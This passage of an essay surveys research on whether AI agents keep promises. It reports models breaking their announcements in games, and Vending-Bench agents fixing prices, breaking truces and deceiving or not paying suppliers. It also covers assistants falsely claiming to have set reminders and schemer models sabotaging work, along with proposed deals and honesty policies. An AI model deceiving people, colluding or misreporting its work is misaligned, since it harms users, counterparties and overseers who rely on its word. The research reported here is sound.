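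| Sabotaging | Doesn't gain | Doesn't gain | The others announced 6 fish in total and he announced 3. He takes 4, and the lake collapses. | 19% |

On average, the models took win-win opportunities about twice as often as selfish ones. But in the diner's dilemma and the public goods game, where a model can profit only at the group's expense, GPT-5 took essentially every opportunity.

The win-win label also depends heavily on the assumption that the other players will do what they announced. In the volunteer's dilemma, a volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1, but if nobody volunteers, they all get −5. If two players have announced that they will volunteer, either can back out and gain 1 as long as the other still volunteers, so backing out counts as win-win. If both back out, everyone gets −5. A player whose partners depart from half of their announcements can't safely assume that the other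 one will volunteer.

### What the models wrote about it

Another model, GPT-5.1, read the reasoning behind 20,428 departures and scored how far each showed awareness of going back on an announcement. Half didn't mention the announcement. Another 30 per cent acknowledged the change in neutral words such as "reconsidering", 12 per cent reasoned about strategy, for example by noting that nobody would see the choice, and only about 5 per cent described the change as lying, betrayal or breaking a promise. The models differed widely, with GPT-5-mini leaving out the announcement in 83 per cent of its departures and Qwen3-235B in 19 per cent.

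Shi and colleagues conclude that most of these departures look more like unreflective pursuit of payoff than deliberate deception. The evidence is fairly weak, because the prompt asked for only brief reasoning and some companies filter the reasoning their models show. What the models did write isn't always reliable either. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained that it had announced a catch of 0 fish to encourage the others to catch more. The judge gave this explanation the highest score for strategic awareness, but it can't be right, since the experimenters had chosen the announcement. In another case, the same model took 5 fish after announcing 0 and correctly observed that "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

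### When agents choose their own words

A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), let the agents write their own announcements. Five agents played each of the six games for ten rounds. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then made their announcements in turn, so later speakers could read the earlier announcements, and each chose its move in private. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. These ratings went into the prompt for the next round.

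Each game ran 20 times with five copies of the same model. The agents broke the following shares of their announcements.

| Game | The difficulty | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma | An expensive order shifts costs to the others | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol bar | Going out is fun only if fewer than half go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Shared lake | The lake collapses if they take too much | 74% | 54% | 10% |
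| Volunteer's dilemma | One player must bear a cost or all suffer | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public goods | The pool also rewards players who put nothing in | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest link | Everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort | 15% | 0% | 25% |

The rates run from 0 per cent, for Claude in the weakest-link game, to 98.6 per cent, for Llama in the bar game. No model was reliable or unreliable in every game. Llama's reliability, for example, differed between the game about fish and the game about dinner.

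About four in five of the broken announcements contradicted what the agent had already written in its private plan. A person who did this would be lying, rather than making a sincere promise and later changing his mind. Nearly all of GPT's breaches in the diner's dilemma were planned, but fewer than one in twenty were in the volunteer's dilemma, where GPT agents usually made an honest announcement and then backed out.

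The instructions may have encouraged the planned breaches, though. The planning prompt asked each agent what it would do and, separately, what it would say in public, which suggests that the two might differ. The prompt for the final choice then reminded the agent of its plan. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect what produces the model's choice.

### Honest agents that don't cooperate

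The payoffs explain Claude's perfect record in the weakest-link game. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and gets three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own. If everyone else chooses 5, a player gets 5 for choosing 5 and only 4 for choosing 4. "I'll choose 5" is therefore self-committing, like Susan's message about the restaurant. The Claude agents announced 5, chose 5 and got the highest possible payoff in every round. The GPT agents kept 85 per cent of their announcements in this game but earned only 0.62 on average.

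In the diner's dilemma, where "I'll order cheap" isn't self-committing, the Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round but only 6 per cent in the second. The rate fell because they stopped announcing "cheap", not because they changed what they ordered. Their average payoff stayed at about 2, which is what everyone gets when everyone orders the expensive dish. The breach rate later rose again, to between 12 and 28 per cent. The first-round instructions didn't mention further rounds, so the agents had no reason at that stage to protect a reputation.

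In the public goods game, the GPT and Claude agents at first broke nearly all their announcements, but by the tenth round they broke fewer than one in ten. By then the GPT agents were putting almost nothing into the pool. The payoffs imply that the Claude agents were each putting in about 2 of their 5 tokens, so they had become more cooperative as well as more honest.

In the diner's dilemma, the Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Each earned 2.99 on average, almost the 3 that each gets when everyone orders the cheap dish. If they had all kept their word, each would have earned 2. The GPT agents broke their word just as often, but they announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one, and earned 2.

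The Llama agents had little reason to complain about one another's false announcements, since they all did better than the announcements had led them to expect. Even so, they gave one another an average trust rating of 1.07, where 1 meant that the other agent would definitely defect or lie. With only two dishes on the menu, an announcement that is false 98 per cent of the time is as informative as one that is true 98 per cent of the time, provided the listener has learned to reverse it. In the bar game, however, the Llama agents announced that they would go and then almost always stayed at home, so each got about 0, although two of them could have gone and received 10 each.

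### Groups of different models

Agents from different companies may not share an understanding of what an announcement means. Shi and colleagues had a single Llama agent play the diner's dilemma with four GPT agents. The Llama agent's average payoff was 0.82 a round, while the GPT agents averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, the Llama agent got 0.02 and the others 2.62. The Llama agent did slightly worse when it spoke last, after hearing everyone else. Groups that mixed only Claude and GPT had no such gap. About nine in ten of their announcements were false in the first round, but by the fourth all the agents truthfully announced "expensive" and each got 2.

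Shi and colleagues think Llama treats other agents' announcements as commitments and adjusts to them, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. The payoffs are consistent with Llama adjusting to the agents it plays with. If the other four agents always ordered the expensive dish, the Llama agent must have ordered the cheap one in about 30% of rounds with GPT agents and 50% with Claude agents, compared with nearly every round with other Llama agents.

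Other results fit the explanation less well. The Llama agent's order matched what the majority had announced only slightly more than half the time, about as often as a coin toss would have. When two Llama agents were grouped with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 and the GPT agents only 1.53, which is hard to explain if Llama is simply too trusting. The gaps were also much smaller in the public goods game. An agent's behaviour among copies of itself seems to be a poor guide to how it will do in a mixed group, but the reason is still unclear.

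### Four ways to make cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, ask a different question. They don't test whether agents do what they announced, but which arrangements lead selfish agents to cooperate. They compare four:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and again, and see one another's past moves.
- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but see a record of each new partner's past moves. In a fuller version, the record also covers the moves of the partner's earlier partners, and so on back.
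- **Mediation.** Each player may hand over the decision to a mediator, whose rule everybody knows in advance. The mediator's choice depends on who else has handed over theirs.
- **Contracts.** The players agree on payments between themselves that depend on what each one does.

Two farmers who choose at the same time could use either of the last two. Suppose the village miller announces that he will send both men to help if both leave the decision to him, and that if only one does, he will keep that man at home. A farmer then never does worse by leaving the decision to the miller. If his neighbour has left it to the miller, he gets 2 by doing the same and at most 0 by deciding for himself. The farmers could instead sign a contract under which anyone who stays at home pays the other 1.5. A farmer then does better to help, whatever his neighbour does. If his neighbour helps, he gets 2 by helping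 and 1.5 by staying at home. If his neighbour stays at home, he gets 0.5 by helping and 0 by staying at home, because the two payments cancel out.

*CoopEval* proves that all four arrangements can work in principle. If some combination of moves in a one-shot game would give every player more than they get in a Nash equilibrium of that game, then with a mediator or a contract the players can get those higher payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium. Repetition, and reputation with the fuller record, also make this possible if the continuation probability is high enough. The proof uses a version of grim trigger in which the plan that players must stick to may include proposing and accepting a particular mediator or contract. As with the folk theorem, universal defection is still an equilibrium under every arrangement.

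Tewolde and colleagues' experiment used a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a game in which an investor decides whether to trust a partner who can share the proceeds or keep them, and the traveler's dilemma. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets $2 extra and the other loses $2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly until both name $2.

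The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned before answering. Each player was told to maximise its own points and played in every possible match-up. The continuation probability was 0.8, well above the 0.5 needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation in this prisoner's dilemma. The records went back three rounds. In games with a mediator or a contract, each agent proposed one and the agents voted on which to use.

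The scores below put the payoff from universal defection at 0 and the payoff from full cooperation at 1.

| Arrangement | Average score, all six models equally common | Average score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's own moves only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

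Without any arrangement, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost all the time. The people in the experiments described earlier cooperated much more often in games they played only once. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the models, unlike those people, were told to care only about their own points.

Reputation was surprisingly ineffective at sustaining cooperation. In theory, a fuller record of a partner's behaviour should help, but these models cooperated less when they had one. They also cooperated less when another round was more likely, though that should have given them more to lose. They even cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record. The models were evidently much better at sustaining cooperation with one familiar partner than at using a stranger's history, which medieval merchants apparently managed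 to do by letter.

### What enforcement adds

Mediators and contracts need an external enforcer. In *CoopEval* this was the software that ran the game, which made the mediator's moves and transferred the payments. Repetition had no enforcer, and its figure was 0.59, compared with 0.70 and 0.80 for the enforced mechanisms. Enforcement therefore seems to recover between a quarter and a half of the cooperation that repetition fails to achieve.

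That estimate is rough. The scores vary enough from game to game that the ranges for repetition and mediation overlap. Agents with a mediator or contract could also make proposals and vote on them, whereas agents in the repeated games had only each other's past moves to guide them. Some of the difference may come from agreeing on a plan, and agents in the repeated games might have scored above 0.59 if they could have talked beforehand.

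Some of the difference also comes from particular models. GPT-4o scored only 0.24 with a mediator. In some cases it identified one move as better whatever the others did, but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Contracts move money between players, so one model can score more than 1 at another's expense. Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 with contracts, while Claude, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes "overly nice", averaged 0.56.

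Tewolde and colleagues simulated competition over 1,000 steps in a population where models that earned more became more common. With no arrangement in place, the few cooperative agents died out and the score fell to 0.02. It rose to 0.99 with repetition and to almost 1 with mediators and contracts. There is no score for reputation because the method doesn't work for it. Once the weaker players had gone, enforcement did almost no better than repetition alone. An agent in a real market can't count on the weaker players being gone, since it may have to deal with whatever models its customers and suppliers use.

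### Truces between vending machines

In these games the researchers fix the payoffs and the moves. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, gives the models more freedom. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, and its score is the money in its bank account at the end. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location.

In July 2026, Andon Labs reported a simulated vending contest between Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), the models could email each other under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices after learning they would compete on a busy San Francisco street. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15.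 The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (TechCrunch, quoted in Reece, 2026).

This is a prisoner's dilemma with three players. Each bottle earns a profit of 65 cents at $2.15 and 64 cents at $2.14. If customers buy from the cheapest machine and split equally when prices tie, a seller that undercuts the others by a cent triples its sales and nearly triples its profit until they respond. Unlike a player in a one-time game, though, the seller faces the same rivals for the rest of the year.

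TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the runs, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts aren't adjusted for how many truces each model joined, and a model that joined more had more to break.

They were also agreements to fix prices. If a promise to do wrong doesn't bind, as seems plausible for the promise to steal a cow, the models that broke these pacts wronged nobody. Customers also paid a little less for their drinks as a result. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements anyway, so it doesn't seem to have broken the pacts out of concern for the law. The simplest explanation is that its goal was to make as much money as possible, and both making and breaking the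 pacts looked profitable. We can't tell from the count whether it would break a lawful agreement, or how it would behave with a different goal.

Models differ in how readily they make such pacts. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described a contest between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in which only Fable 5 proposed price collusion. In some of Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

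Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that none of these three later models colluded, though they met in only four competitive games. All three still deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. Grok 4.7 had a written policy of not mentioning accidental duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four games, kept goods it hadn't paid for. A supplier who ships before being paid is in the first farmer's position, and GPT-6 Sol might not pay him.

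## Can people and AI systems make promises the other can rely on?

An assistant that writes "I'll remind you tomorrow" makes a promise, at least in form, and so does a company that offers an AI system a later reward for honest work. The law gives neither promisee much help. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that an AI agent generally isn't a legal person who must answer for a breach, though the people or companies behind it may be liable. An AI system also can't sue when someone breaks a promise to it.

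The vending-machine agents apparently broke their pacts because doing so looked profitable. An everyday assistant gains nothing by breaking its promises to users, but it often fails to keep them.

### Debtor, creditor, condition and release

Computer scientists who build systems of many interacting programs have their own definition of a commitment. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) treats it as a relation between a debtor, a creditor, a condition the debtor is to bring about, and the group within which the commitment is made. In the harvest game, the second farmer is the debtor and the first is the creditor. The condition is that the second farmer helps tomorrow, and the group is the village, whose customs apply and which settles disputes.

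The debtor discharges the commitment by bringing the condition about, and can cancel it only as the group's rules allow. Release is a separate act that only the creditor or the group can perform, and it counts as neither success nor failure. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed version in *Empty Commitments*, where the debtor owes the creditor an action within a certain time once a triggering condition holds, unless released. "If you help me today, I'll help you before dark tomorrow, unless you let me off" has all of these parts.

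A program can be a debtor in this sense even if it meets no philosopher's conditions for making a promise. Singh also insists that whether a commitment has been kept depends on the facts, not on what anyone believes. Committing to make the sky green is different from committing to make it look green to the creditor.

### Reminders that never come

The second farmer could come tomorrow but would rather not, whereas a chatbot that promises a reminder may have no means of sending one, because many chatbots run only when a user writes to them. Tang and colleagues call this an empty commitment. The chatbot's set-up already determines whether it will keep the promise, so people can check this as soon as it makes the promise.

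In one test, four fairly small open models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, answered 293 requests for something to happen later, such as a reminder to pay the rent, word that software has finished running, or a call from a human colleague. The models had no tools and no information about what they could do between messages. They failed in 45.9 per cent of replies, promising something impossible in 37.2 per cent and falsely reporting in another 8.7 per cent that they had already done what the user asked ("Done! I've set a reminder"). In most of the remaining replies, they told the user plainly that they couldn't help or explained another way to get it done.

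OpenAI's much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4 per cent of replies and never falsely claimed to have done something. It also graded all the replies, including its own, though that seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The 45.9 per cent figure depends heavily on what people ask for. The researchers wrote about half of the requests themselves, including all those to send something later and nearly all those to remember something next time, which models handled worst. On real commands to voice assistants, the small models failed about a quarter of the time. Human annotators also found the grading too harsh. Even if every reply of the kind they disputed counts as a success, the overall rate is still at least 31.5 per cent.

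Giving the models a scheduler cut failures to 14.8 per cent but made a new kind possible, in which a model promises a reminder and never sets it. This happened with 7.6 per cent of the promises that needed the scheduler. A user can't rely on "I'll remind you at nine" from an assistant without a scheduler. If the assistant has one, there is about a 92 per cent chance that it has scheduled some task, though Tang and colleagues didn't check whether the task was set for the right time. The promise is worded the same either way, and the user often can't see which kind of assistant he is talking to.

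Tang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first adds a few facts to the model's instructions, such as that the model runs only when the user sends a message. The second adds those facts and also tells the model to use the right tool or say no. In the third, a checker reviews each finished reply, and the model rewrites any that fail.

| Remedy | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Change in needless refusals with a scheduler |
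|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | – |
| Facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | +1.9 points |
| Facts and orders | 5.3% | 10.4% | +8.8 points |
| Check and rewrite | 3.4% | 2.3% | +0.8 points |

The facts alone help only when the honest answer is no. The orders prevent more empty promises, but they also make models turn down reminders they could have set. Rewriting seems to work best, but the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the results, so its scores may be too high. Rewriting doesn't set any reminders, but it replaces a false promise with an honest refusal, so the user knows to set an alarm.

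### Who can let an assistant off?

An assistant that works for a whole team may make one person a promise and hear from others before it has kept it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation in a simulated company chat. In a typical episode, Alice asks the assistant to book a room once the agenda is final, and it agrees. Later, someone sends a message calling off the booking, and then the agenda becomes final.

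Wei and colleagues varied the message's sender and wording across 1,440 episodes, and they report results for six models on 1,080 of them. They follow the usual view that only the promisee can release a promisor, but they also allow release by anyone the promisee or the employer has authorised. So if an assistant has promised Alice that it will book a room, and a colleague without that authority says "don't book it", the assistant should book the room anyway or ask Alice.

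The table shows what the models did without any stated rule about who may cancel.

| Model | Dropped the promise though nobody had cancelled | Dropped it without asking Alice, on the word of a colleague or bot with no authority | Carried it out after Alice herself had cancelled | Carried it out because a colleague revived it after Alice had cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 18% | 69% | 94% |
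| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 19% | 39% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 61% | 39% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 64% | 0% | 72% |
| GPT-6-luna | 36% | 58% | 8% | 72% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 28% | 0% | 8% |

The smaller models tended to carry out the promise even after Alice had released them from it. Qwen3.5-9B would acknowledge her message, say that it wouldn't book the room, and then book it a few turns later. The larger models kept track of what people had said but dropped their promises too easily. When a colleague cancelled outright instead of hinting, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise 89 per cent of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 83 per cent. If Alice knew that a colleague would do this, she would have at best a 17 per cent chance of getting her room, well below the one-third chance that the first farmer needs before he will help.

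Some of this is forgetting rather than obedience, since Llama dropped the promise about as often when nobody had cancelled it. One kind of task also left out the text the assistant was supposed to post, so several models asked for it instead of acting.

It isn't obvious what an assistant should do when Alice's manager cancels. Singh lets the group release a debtor, so a firm could give its managers that power. Wei and colleagues therefore don't count obeying a manager's cancellation as an error when nobody has stated a rule.

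They then added a paragraph saying that only the person who made a request, or someone that person names, may cancel it, and that the assistant should check with the requester if anyone else tries. The larger models then mostly stopped giving way to unauthorised cancellations, but the smaller ones still carried out promises after a valid release. Adding a note to remind them whom they owed could make this worse. After a release by Alice or her delegate, Gemma still acted 53 per cent of the time without the note and 74 per cent with it, because the note still listed an open commitment to Alice after she had cancelled. When the note also recorded the release, the rate fell to 32 per cent.

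An assistant can keep such a record itself. Wei and colleagues gave five of the models a ledger for recording each promise, whom it was made to, and any change in its status. With the ledger, Qwen3.5-9B acted after a valid release 6 per cent of the time, down from 67 per cent. But without the rule about who may cancel, in 42 to 85 per cent of cases the models also recorded cancellations by people who had no right to make them, and then acted on those entries. The ledger and the rule worked best together. The figures below count an episode as correct only if the assistant did the right thing and told Alice when she needed to know.

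| Model | Neither | Rule only | Ledger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32% | 44% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36% | 59% | 35% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 35% | 27% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35% | 63% | 39% | 73% |
| GPT-6-luna | 29% | 49% | 43% | 83% |

GPT-6-luna is the only model for which adding the ledger to the rule produced a gain clearly larger than chance would produce. GPT-6.1 Sol, which never acted after a valid release, got 81 per cent right with the rule alone.

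Better records and clearer rules help an assistant that has no reason to break its word, but they would do less for a system that gained by breaking it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* argues that compensation can't undo every harm, and proposes a way to prevent breaches whether or not the agent is willing to comply, which would be external enforcement.

### When the AI system has to go first

Researchers call an AI system misaligned if its goals conflict with those its developer intended, and a schemer if it hides this. A developer might suspect that its system is a schemer and is doing poor work on purpose. LessWrong's *Dealmaking (AI)* describes research into offering AI systems compensation for safe and useful work. In most of these proposals, the system works first and the developer compensates it later, so the system is in the position of the first farmer and the developer is in that of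 the second.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, considers deals with AI systems that have little chance of seizing power themselves. Such a system might show its developer how it has been deceiving people, stop sabotaging safety research, or point out security holes. In return, the developer would donate money to a foundation that serves the system's interests. Stastny and colleagues think the main obstacle is that people may struggle to make their side of the deal credible.

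Suppose the system loses 1 by helping, as in the harvest game, and values the reward at *V*. If it thinks it has a probability *p* of receiving the reward, it gains from helping only if *pV* is more than 1. At *p* = 0.1, the reward has to be worth more than 10. Stastny and colleagues agree that a developer can make up for doubt by offering more, but warn that implausibly high offers are harder to believe. If doubling the offer always halves the system's confidence, *pV* stays the same, so raising an inadequate offer doesn't help.

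They would keep most of the money invested until the world has settled down and people have better tools for checking whether the system kept its side of the deal. The delay helps with the system's own promises, many of which nobody can check today. It also gives the system a reason to want people to stay in control, since they are the ones who will pay it. But a system that cares much less about the distant future won't be interested. If it discounts each year by 10 per cent, a reward of 3 in ten years' time is worth about 1.05 to it now, so it would have to be about 96 per cent sure of being paid.

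Nobody knows whether AI systems want anything. Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AI systems at Redwood Research, told Transformer in *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) that the systems only need to act as if they can make deals. If an offer changes what a system does, the developer has a reason to make the offer.

### Trustees and go-betweens

The foundation in Stastny and colleagues' proposal would have trustees who represent the AI system and help it decide how to use the money, as long as the use isn't illegal or dangerous. The system would then have to trust mainly the trustees rather than the company. Money the company has already given away is also better evidence of commitment than a pledge, since it would be hard to get back. But the law isn't designed to protect an AI beneficiary, so Stastny and colleagues also want trustees who care about the job.

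*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) relies on ordinary contracts between people. A company signs a contract with each of several individuals, who publicly recommend that AI systems work for it. If the systems do the work safely and would spend the money acceptably, the company must pay these individuals, and each of them can sue if it doesn't. Each individual also promises the AI systems to spend the money as the systems ask. No court would enforce this promise, so the systems would choose people they trusted to keep it.

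Nardo expects AI systems to spread their agreements over several human go-betweens in different countries. Suppose each go-between has an 80 per cent chance of keeping his word, independently of the others. An AI system will get 80 per cent of the money on average however many it uses, but using five instead of one cuts its chance of getting nothing from one in five to about one in 3,000. This matters most to a system that would be satisfied with a modest sum.

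Katalina Hernandez, a lawyer who works on AI governance, replied to the proposal by asking what would stop a company from bankrupting the go-betweens or quietly settling with them. Another reader worried that the go-betweens might keep the money, and suggested that an escrow agent hold it while the go-betweens only judge whether the AI system had earned it. Nardo now thinks the arrangement's credibility will come mostly from particular people's habit of keeping promises, and less from legal or cryptographic devices.

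Neither scheme helps if people promise what isn't theirs to give. A company can pay money, but it can't, on its own authority, grant an AI system legal rights or a share of what future generations own. If it promised these things, it couldn't keep the promise, just as a chatbot without a scheduler can't keep a promise to send a reminder.

### Marking the offers that are real

Researchers often put AI systems in made-up situations to see what they will do, so a system that receives an offer has good reason to suspect a test. Suppose accepting an offer means giving up 1 unit for a promised reward of 3, and the system can't tell real offers from fake ones. If there are more than two fake offers for every real one, the chance that an offer is real is below one third, and the system should refuse, even if everyone who makes a real offer keeps their promise.

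Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* (2025), by Lukas Finnveden, proposes three policies to deal with this. A developer could refuse to run tests that involve fake deals, while still running other tests. It could choose a special string of characters and never lie to a system in any conversation where the developer has used that string. It could also promise to compensate systems that suffer by helping people, especially those that someone had deceived.

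Researchers can still run as many tests as they like without the string, because only lies told with it present would damage its credibility. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) works out the details for an imaginary company called MAGMA. Only a few administrators could put a statement between "honesty tags", and the company would filter the tags out of anything customers typed. It would log every authorised use and publish a quarterly report on whether it had followed the rules. Employees could report violations without fear of retaliation.

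The draft allows two exceptions. False statements may appear between the tags in the text a model first learns from, because people will discuss the tags online. The company may also test some models with false tagged statements, but only after training those models not to treat the tags as a sign of truth.

A tag by itself isn't credible, since a dishonest company would use one too. The logs, public reports and whistleblower protections make it somewhat more credible, because they make a lie more likely to come out. But a company could invent an honesty policy just as it could invent a deal, and Forethought concedes that the policy works only if the model believes the company has really adopted it.

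Finnveden proposes making the commitment early and in public. Later models would then learn from years of argument about it between people who had no reason to pretend, and a capable model might be able to tell that the arguments were genuine. That seems plausible, though it depends on models being able to detect the forgeries a company could produce.

The promise of compensation is meant to work even when the system doubts a particular offer, because a system that expects to be compensated later can treat offers as genuine. But it then has to believe the promise of compensation. This is a little like handing the first farmer a cash deposit, which only replaced one doubtful promise with another. Finnveden would also have to cap the payments, because no company could compensate a system that gave up an 80 per cent chance of taking over the world. Forethought's draft states only an intention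 to compensate, although it commits the company to saving its deployed models so that it could pay them later.

Researchers can also damage their credibility before any policy exists. Finnveden criticises an earlier experiment on "sleeper agents", in which researchers offered a model something much like a deal and didn't follow through when the model confessed.

### Deals that finish today

If both sides can deliver within minutes, neither has to trust the other for long. Stastny and colleagues recommend immediate payment where a system can show at once that its behaviour has improved, partly because this builds a record of promises kept. A developer could also pay first, because it would lose little if a system took a small payment and did nothing. A system that reveals its secrets first can't take them back if the developer doesn't pay.

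Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks, sometimes with a promise to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. According to Transformer, Claude accepted such a deal more than 75 per cent of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But the money had no more effect than a chance to take its objection to Fish, who works on the welfare of Anthropic's models. The experiment is better evidence that people can keep a promise to an AI system than that payment changes its behaviour.

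Finnveden thinks it set a good precedent but notes that some of what Claude read about Anthropic's training was false. He suggests telling the model in such cases that other statements may be untrue but that the researchers will keep these particular commitments.

A quick deal also avoids some confusion about who made it. Many copies of a model may be running at once, and a copy that agrees to something in one conversation normally does not remember it in the next. For longer deals, Stastny and colleagues suggest putting a summary of the agreement into later conversations or training the model on documents about it. The summary would serve much the same purpose as Wei and colleagues' ledger. Even so, a copy that reads it would be keeping a promise that another copy made, and Vanberg's students in Jena were less likely to keep other people's promises than their own.

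Only some exchanges between an AI system and its developer can be completed this quickly. A system can show that it has been failing a test on purpose by passing it, and a developer can check that in an afternoon, but nobody can verify so quickly that the system will never sabotage anything again. The law professor Peter Salib also told Transformer that a system which exposes itself as misaligned invites its developers to alter it or keep it out of use. If the system cares about that, immediate payment isn't enough. It also needs a promise about how the developer will treat it afterwards, which takes much longer to keep.

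### A promisee who can't check

Mikhail Samin, replying to Nardo, objected that an AI system can hardly tell whether a company has signed the contracts or is faking the system's surroundings. Nardo agreed that this is a big problem. Payment raises the same problem. In Singh's example, the developer promises to pay by making the sky green, but if it controls everything the system sees, it can make the sky look green with fewer resources.

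The usual reasons for keeping a promise are weaker when a company makes one to its own AI model, because the company chooses most of what the model learns. The model can't retaliate for a breach it never discovers. Concern for its reputation won't keep the company honest either if its later partners are also its own models, since it could hide the breach from them too.

However, a trustee or go-between outside the company will know if the money doesn't arrive, whatever the company has told its models, and can sue or go to the newspapers. That is the best argument for involving such people. Forethought's policy also forbids the company from removing evidence of its own violations from later models' training data, but an AI system would have to trust the company to obey that rule too.

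Nardo thinks it would be easier to make credible promises to a system that uses the internet freely than to one that sees only what its developer allows. It is easy to fake an email from someone the system trusts, but harder to fake a long video call. But a developer that suspects its system of scheming has good reason to restrict what the system can do and see, so it may be hardest to convince the systems with which deals would be most useful.

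Trust can be reasonable even when the person trusting can't check whether a promise is kept. Frank, on his deathbed, could never find out whether his wife Emily would make peace with their daughter, but he had known Emily for years and so had reason to trust her. Nardo makes a similar point about AI systems, which learn from an enormous amount of writing about how people behave, including how often they keep their word, a record that would be hard to fake. But Frank knew he was talking to his wife, while an AI system may be unable to tell whether an offer comes from its developer, a customer or a researcher running a test. Until it can, knowing that some people are trustworthy won't help it much.
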